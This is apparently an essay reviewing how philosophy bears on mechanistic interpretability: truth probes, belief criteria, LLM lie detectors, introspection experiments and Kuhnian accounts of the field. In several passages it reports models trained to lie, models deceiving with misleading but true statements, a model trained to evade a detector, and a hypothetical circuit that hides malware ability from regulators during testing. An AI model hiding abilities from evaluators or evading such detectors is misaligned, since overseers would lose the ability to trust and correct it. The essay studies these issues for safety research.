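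Marks and Tegmark also changed the model's activations directly. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and added the difference while the model processed a false translation. They then measured how far this moved the model toward labelling the translation true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true with the same confidence as it normally labels true ones. When the difference was computed from plain and negated statements about cities, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85. It scored 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false.

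Logistic regression, a more common kind of probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 with the same training data, although it classified the translations about as accurately. This is good evidence for the point about the uncle, since a probe can be accurate and still find a direction that has much less effect on the model's behavior.

The intervention is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text, without any true or false labels, scored 0.70 and 0.54. True translations tend to be likely text (the correlation was 0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model), so the experiment can't fully separate truth from likelihood.

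The philosophers' critique shaped Marks and Tegmark's study, but mainly its data. The interventions test the requirement of use, but Marks and Tegmark trace them to earlier machine-learning research, including work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, and point out that Levinstein and Herrmann ran no such experiments. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they can't tell truth from what people commonly believe. They were looking for one component of a lie detector, and they explicitly leave deception out of their study.

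### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The state is generally right on matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
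- **Uniformity.** It works the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output.

A state can meet these criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of the state as a belief. This lets researchers make progress without first settling whether models "really" believe anything. The evidence so far is mixed. Friedman and Duede read Marks and Tegmark's results as support for accuracy and uniformity, but note that Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on use unclear. They also cite Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found two truth-related directions rather than one. One generalises to new statements and topics, and the other is sensitive to whether a statement is negated.

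Herrmann and Levinstein had practical reasons for looking inside models for beliefs. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't collect winnings. They also thought models offered little behaviour to study because they only output text. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now that models search the web, write and run code, and send emails.

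### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built on this exchange in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, citing both Levinstein and Herrmann's criticisms and Marks and Tegmark's probes as background. They also warn that easy tests can mislead. One kind of probe looked promising on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but other researchers found it ineffective on a more realistic model, which had learned its behaviour from an imperfect reward signal.

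*Did you lie* describes tests of lie detectors on 13 models that researchers trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said, which most earlier test models lacked good evidence of. When a prompt told a model to lie, detectors did better on more capable models. When the lying came from training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. This is worrying because a developer would most want to catch lying that nobody asked for. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

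Some older difficulties have also persisted. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's on altered versions of statements, and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports spurious correlations and failures with role-play, which philosophers distinguish from lying.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026), Berger, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that truth probes only make sense as deception detectors if all deception is lying. This distinction between lying and deceiving led directly to his experiment on three open-source models, in which he found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A probe that detects only falsehoods would miss such statements.

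### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede raise a different objection to belief probes. They argue that a state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some extent, as beliefs do. But the lawyer's acceptance ends with the trial. Beliefs stay the same from one context to the next and respond to evidence, while acceptances depend on what is at stake.

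A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false can't show whether it has found what a model believes or what it has merely accepted. Lie detection depends on this distinction, because if a model had accepted a false claim for the length of a conversation, a probe that detected acceptance would find no mismatch between the model's internal state and its words.

Intentions, which deception requires, are no easier to identify. Friedman and Duede discuss a paper in which Iwan Williams looked for intentions in language models. In one example, a model writing a rhyming couplet has settled on "hat" as the last word but writes a line that would also work with "cat". Williams counts this against calling the model's state an intention, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan too.

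Friedman and Duede's remedy is to start from behaviour. They say researchers should vary a model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and see what changes. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject. Friedman and Duede think this is worth knowing whether or not the views were beliefs.

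It doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, though, because the models may have responded to evidence or just to a new context. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, which is a large part of why researchers want to look inside models. Researchers could combine the two approaches by finding a candidate belief with a probe, then checking whether it stays the same when the stakes change and shifts when the evidence does. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, so their objection is mainly to probes as researchers use them now.

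Friedman and Duede therefore disagree with Williams and colleagues less than their paper's title suggests. Both groups draw on a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues about the need for behavioural research in neuroscience, and both want to combine behavioural and internal evidence. Friedman and Duede accept that MI may produce important results, but doubt that these will contribute the most to our understanding of models. The two groups differ more over belief. Friedman and Duede think researchers can learn when to trust a model without deciding whether it believes anything. Williams and colleagues can't set that question aside when they study lying, because on their definition lying requires beliefs.

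### Three circuits

Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to decide what to do with its findings. Williams and colleagues imagine that researchers have found three circuits. One recognises when regulators are testing the model and hides dangerous abilities, such as writing malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. When a user reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, the third withholds a diagnosis and sends the user to emergency care.

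Williams and colleagues argue that standard MI methods might flag all three circuits as deceptive, because each conceals information that the model contains. But developers should remove only the malware circuit, which evades regulation. They should keep the address circuit and perhaps strengthen it, since users have no right to that information, and keep the chest-pain circuit while making sure that it recognises emergencies accurately. These judgements depend on who is entitled to the information and whom the concealment protects. For guidance on such questions, Williams and colleagues point to philosophical work on manipulation, nudging, and people's capacity to form their own beliefs.

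By Williams and colleagues' own definition, however, only the malware circuit clearly involves deception. It has to intentionally leave regulators with the false belief that the model can't write malware, and the intention is the harder part to establish. A model that openly declines to give out an address leaves nobody with a false belief, and neither does one that tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance but offers no diagnosis. Withholding information can be deceptive, but only if it is meant to mislead. So in the example as they describe it, the definition already separates the circuit they would remove from the two they would keep.

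Small changes to the example would make ethics more important. Suppose the model told a stalker that it didn't know the address. If models can lie at all, this would be a lie, just like telling a regulator that it can't write malware, and only an ethical argument could justify treating the two differently. If the model instead openly refused to let regulators test it for malware, it would deceive nobody, but developers should still want to stop it.

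The choice of detector also matters. A truth probe shouldn't react to a plain refusal, which contains no false statement. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to detect knowledge that a model withholds, and such a method could plausibly flag a protected address as well as a hidden ability to write malware. The researchers also trained a model to evade their method, and they recommend using it as one signal among several in an audit. The auditors would have to work out which information the model should withhold.

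## The 2026 revision: introspection, objections and proposals

Williams and colleagues revised their paper twice in 2026. A second version was online by the end of May, and a third followed on 20 November. The third adds a case study on introspection, here meaning a language model's ability to report on its own internal states. It also addresses more objections than the 2025 version and gives practical advice on how MI researchers and philosophers can work together.

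In the November version, but not the May one, Williams and colleagues thank three anonymous referees and an area chair at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The timing fits the conference's 2026 track for position papers, for which NeurIPS (2026) set a deadline of 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September. But referees also comment on papers that a conference rejects, so the thanks don't show that NeurIPS accepted this one.

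### Can a model report on itself?

If models could introspect reliably, researchers could easily check what their probes and SAEs find by asking the model. But a correct answer doesn't have to come from introspection. A man who notices that he is shouting may conclude that he is angry, and his neighbours can conclude the same thing from hearing him. In a 2023 article on introspection in language models, the philosopher Robert Long distinguished this kind of inference from privileged access, in which a system learns about its own states in a way that outsiders can't.

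Long then joined Felix Binder and colleagues on *Looking Inward* (2025), an experiment that tested the distinction. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their answer to a prompt. They trained one model to answer such questions about itself, and trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour to answer the same questions about the first. If the first model's answers relied only on patterns in its behaviour, the second should do about as well.

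Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues also trained a model to behave differently, and its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. This advantage in self-prediction held only for simple tasks, not for those with longer outputs.

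This is decent evidence for some kind of privileged access, but that access may be limited. The model could compute the answer it would give and then report the second character, much as someone can find out how they would finish a sentence by finishing it silently. That requires access to one's own dispositions, but not the ability to inspect the states that produce them.

Philosophers and AI researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) considered a model that estimates its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next word. The model writes a sentence and infers the setting from how odd the sentence is. They accepted this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting causes the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that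 anyone who read the sentence could make the same inference. On their definition, a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments on temperature, models met Comsa and Shanahan's weaker standard but not this one.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study at Anthropic, came closer to testing access to a particular internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it processed a prompt about some concept, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a direction for the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the direction to them on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

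When Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate direction, Claude could have discovered its obsession by reading what it had just written. But in Lindsey's successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything that would reveal the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the result.

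The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on large open-weight models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They separated two questions that Lindsey's measure of success had combined: whether the model knows that something has happened, and whether it knows what. They found two routes to detection. In one, the model infers that something is wrong from the apparent oddness of the prompt. The other seems to give the model direct access to an internal state, but only enough to detect an anomaly, not to identify its content. When the models had to name the injected concept, they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Correct guesses typically came only after the model had written more text, which gave it more evidence.

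Lederman and Mahowald studied different models from Lindsey's, so the 20% result for Opus 4.1 could still include cases in which the model had direct access to the content. Even so, their result changes what a developer should expect from asking a model about its internal states. A model that can report an anomaly but can't identify it would be of some use as an alarm, but it couldn't supply the log of beliefs and goals that Chalmers wants.

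Philosophers were more closely involved in the research in this case than in any other in the paper. Long drew his distinction before the experiment, which he helped carry out, and a second philosopher ran the study that separated detection from identification. In the exchange over belief probes, by contrast, philosophers criticised experiments that others had already finished.

### Armchairs and expertise

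Williams and colleagues had answered four objections in 2025. One is that armchair philosophy is unproductive. They largely agree where philosophers rely on a priori reasoning and arguments about what is possible in principle. But they reply that philosophers of science mostly don't work like that, citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who rebuilt the probes they criticised, and Harding's experimental tests for representation.

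A related objection is that philosophers don't know enough about MI. Williams and colleagues accept that this is true of some, but say that a growing number have training in computer science, neuroscience or cognitive modelling, and that collaborators don't need equal expertise. Philosophers already take on technical advisers, so technical projects could take on philosophical ones. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address how many of these philosophers MI researchers will meet. The Copenhagen group had the advantage of a university with both a centre for the philosophy of AI and a computer science department, and Søgaard belonged to both.

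A possible objection is that MI researchers already engage with philosophy, since they cite Daniel Dennett, Imre Lakatos and Judea Pearl (whom Williams and colleagues count as a philosopher, though he is better known as a computer scientist). Williams and colleagues reply that researchers often borrow from philosophy selectively or incompletely, and that regular collaboration would make their borrowing more precise. They give no example of a borrowing that went wrong.

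### Sharkey's waves

The hardest of the four objections to answer is that MI researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues grant that scientists can contribute to philosophical questions about their own field, and mention Alan Turing. But they think doing it well takes philosophical training and knowledge of the literature. They add that philosophers, who don't have to build anything, are often in a better position to question a field's assumptions. This is in tension with their reply to the objection about armchair philosophy, where they hold up as models philosophers who did build things.

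Williams and colleagues repeat a common description of MI as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, for Kuhn, is a set of shared achievements, concepts and methods that researchers use to decide which problems to work on and what counts as a solution. A field is pre-paradigmatic if it doesn't have a paradigm yet. Most science is routine work within a paradigm. Results that don't fit, called anomalies, can build up until the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may then replace the old one.

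Lee Sharkey, the lead author of *Open Problems*, disputed the description in a June 2025 post called *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic*. He argued that MI had inherited a paradigm from earlier work on brains and artificial networks and had gone through two waves, or mini-paradigms, within it. The first was the study of neurons and circuits in image classifiers, including the work on InceptionV1 by Olah's team. Its anomaly was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in the second wave explained these neurons by superposition and used SAEs to undo it. By 2025 SAEs had produced anomalies of their own, such as feature splitting, and Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis.

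His candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which he had helped to develop. It divides the network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. These should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In principle, such a method would identify the network's computations, whereas an SAE identifies only the states they pass through.

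This is useful philosophy of science by an MI researcher. It organizes scattered complaints about SAEs and gives a reason to look for the fault in a shared assumption. A philosopher might have questioned the word "crisis" more closely. Kuhn thought that scientists live with anomalies all the time and that most turn out to be ordinary puzzles, so a list of problems with SAEs doesn't by itself show that the approach is finished. The history also ends with its author's own method.

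MI researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the same troubles. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's MI team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and judges its progress by empirical feedback. *Open Problems* had called the choice of goals for the field a philosophical question, and the team answered it without waiting for philosophers.

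*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to the anomaly that ended the first wave. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of Olah's co-authors on the InceptionV1 study. He now thinks he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition in that network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs to untangle them first.

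That would be a very deep revision of the field's assumptions, and it came from months of looking at neurons. It counts against the idea that people inside a field are badly placed to question its framing. Williams and colleagues have better support in cases where researchers did their own philosophy and made a mistake. Azaria and Mitchell described their probes as extracting a model's belief, and it took two philosophers to explain at length why accuracy wasn't enough to show that. So the objection seems right about a field's aims and working assumptions, which its members think about constantly, but weaker for concepts such as belief or introspection, which have a long literature that most engineers have had no reason to read.

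### "Prove it!"

The revision also addresses the challenge "Prove it!". A sceptic might grant that the case studies are interesting but still want evidence that philosophy has improved MI.

Some philosophy is relevant to mechanistic interpretability (MI), and the best of it comes from work on causation. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first. MI researchers apply much the same test when they remove a component and see whether the output changes. Philosophers have known for decades that the test has trouble with backup causes. If two people throw rocks at a window and either rock alone would have broken it, the window would have broken without the first rock, and also without the second, so by this test neither throw caused the damage.

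In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite in the revision, the computer scientist Aaron Mueller applied this literature to neural networks. If two components can each produce an output alone, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller also discussed chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival. Likewise, one component can affect a second, which affects the output, even though removing the first wouldn't change the output. Someone who traces a circuit link by link could therefore include parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.

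This helps researchers see what their main experimental method can miss, and suggests that they should remove components in combination as well as singly. But Kevin Wang and colleagues had already run into backups in 2022, while tracing how the small language model GPT-2 works out which name should complete a sentence. When they disabled the components that copy the name, others took over the job. Philosophers explain why backups were bound to cause problems and how general those problems are, but the experiment would have made researchers deal with them anyway.

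Causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, is a stronger example. One of its developers, Thomas Icard, is a philosopher at Stanford. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and again on 4 + 5 + 6. The activation that supposedly holds the first sum should stand for 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. The researcher copies that activation from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 12, the copied 9 plus the third number, 3. Williams and colleagues mention in a footnote that formal philosophical work on causation and explanation influenced the framework. It also draws heavily on Pearl's mathematics, so philosophy deserves only part of the credit.

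None of these examples shows that MI needs philosophy in the ordinary sense that it can't manage without it. Showing that would require knowing what MI researchers would have done otherwise. They might have found the same thing later, or borrowed it from psychologists, who have long compared people's knowledge of themselves with other people's knowledge of them. A convincing case would be a problem that MI researchers had been stuck on for years until a philosophical idea helped them solve it. Feature splitting could have been one, but pluralism implies only that some of it isn't worth worrying about, and doesn't fix the technical faults in SAEs.

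Williams and colleagues write in the body of the paper that dialogue with philosophers would bring MI "greater and more efficient progress", which is easier to defend than the title's claim that MI needs philosophy. Their examples support the weaker claim to some extent. If Azaria and Mitchell had known what philosophers require of a belief, they could have tested before publishing whether the model used the information.

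It also matters whether MI needs philosophy or philosophers. Mueller, a computer scientist, used Lewis's ideas, and Sharkey used Kuhn's. Both cases suggest that MI benefits from philosophical ideas, but they count against the view that professional philosophers have to supply them. The introspection studies are better evidence that MI needs philosophers, since Long and Lederman took part in the experiments.

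### Proposals and practice

Some of the advice in the revision is for individual MI researchers, and it is modest and easy to act on. For an overview of a philosophical topic, Williams and colleagues recommend the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the journal *Philosophy Compass*, and several publishers' series of handbooks and short introductions. Researchers who want a collaborator can start with the philosophers the paper cites.

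Philosophers have to make their work technically informed. Given Williams and colleagues' remarks about armchair philosophy, this means following the experiments closely enough to know what they can establish, and sometimes running them. This is demanding because MI changes quickly, and the field may abandon a method before a philosophy journal publishes an article about it.

In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Elsie Jang proposes that philosophers work at the frontier of research and do history and philosophy of science in real time, which would deal with the delay. They would be there when a team chooses what to measure, and wouldn't have to reconstruct the choice from a paper two years later. Jang starts from the same article by Laplane and colleagues that Williams and colleagues cite. But her case study of such work is the history of MI by Sharkey, who is an MI researcher.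 Her example shows that the work is worth doing close to the research, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory should hire a philosopher to do it or give its own researchers the time.

An embedded philosopher would also lose some of the distance that Williams and colleagues value. Such a philosopher may find it harder to tell coworkers who have spent a year on SAEs that the units they are looking for don't exist. Visiting positions or shared projects with a university would reduce this problem, but would give the philosopher less access to unpublished models and results.

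For the field as a whole, Williams and colleagues point to workshops, the proposal that has most visibly been put into practice. The workshop "Philosophy Meets Machine Learning" took place in July 2026 at ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, which brought philosophical work to researchers who would be unlikely to travel to a philosophy conference. Any effect on experiments will be visible only in later papers.

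AI companies already employ some philosophers. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, co-wrote Anthropic's 2023 paper on using SAEs to find features, although she is known mainly for her work on Claude's character. Her role differs from the post Jang has in mind, which would involve studying how interpretability researchers reason. So far, collaboration has mostly depended on people who happened to know both fields, as with Long's part in *Looking Inward*.
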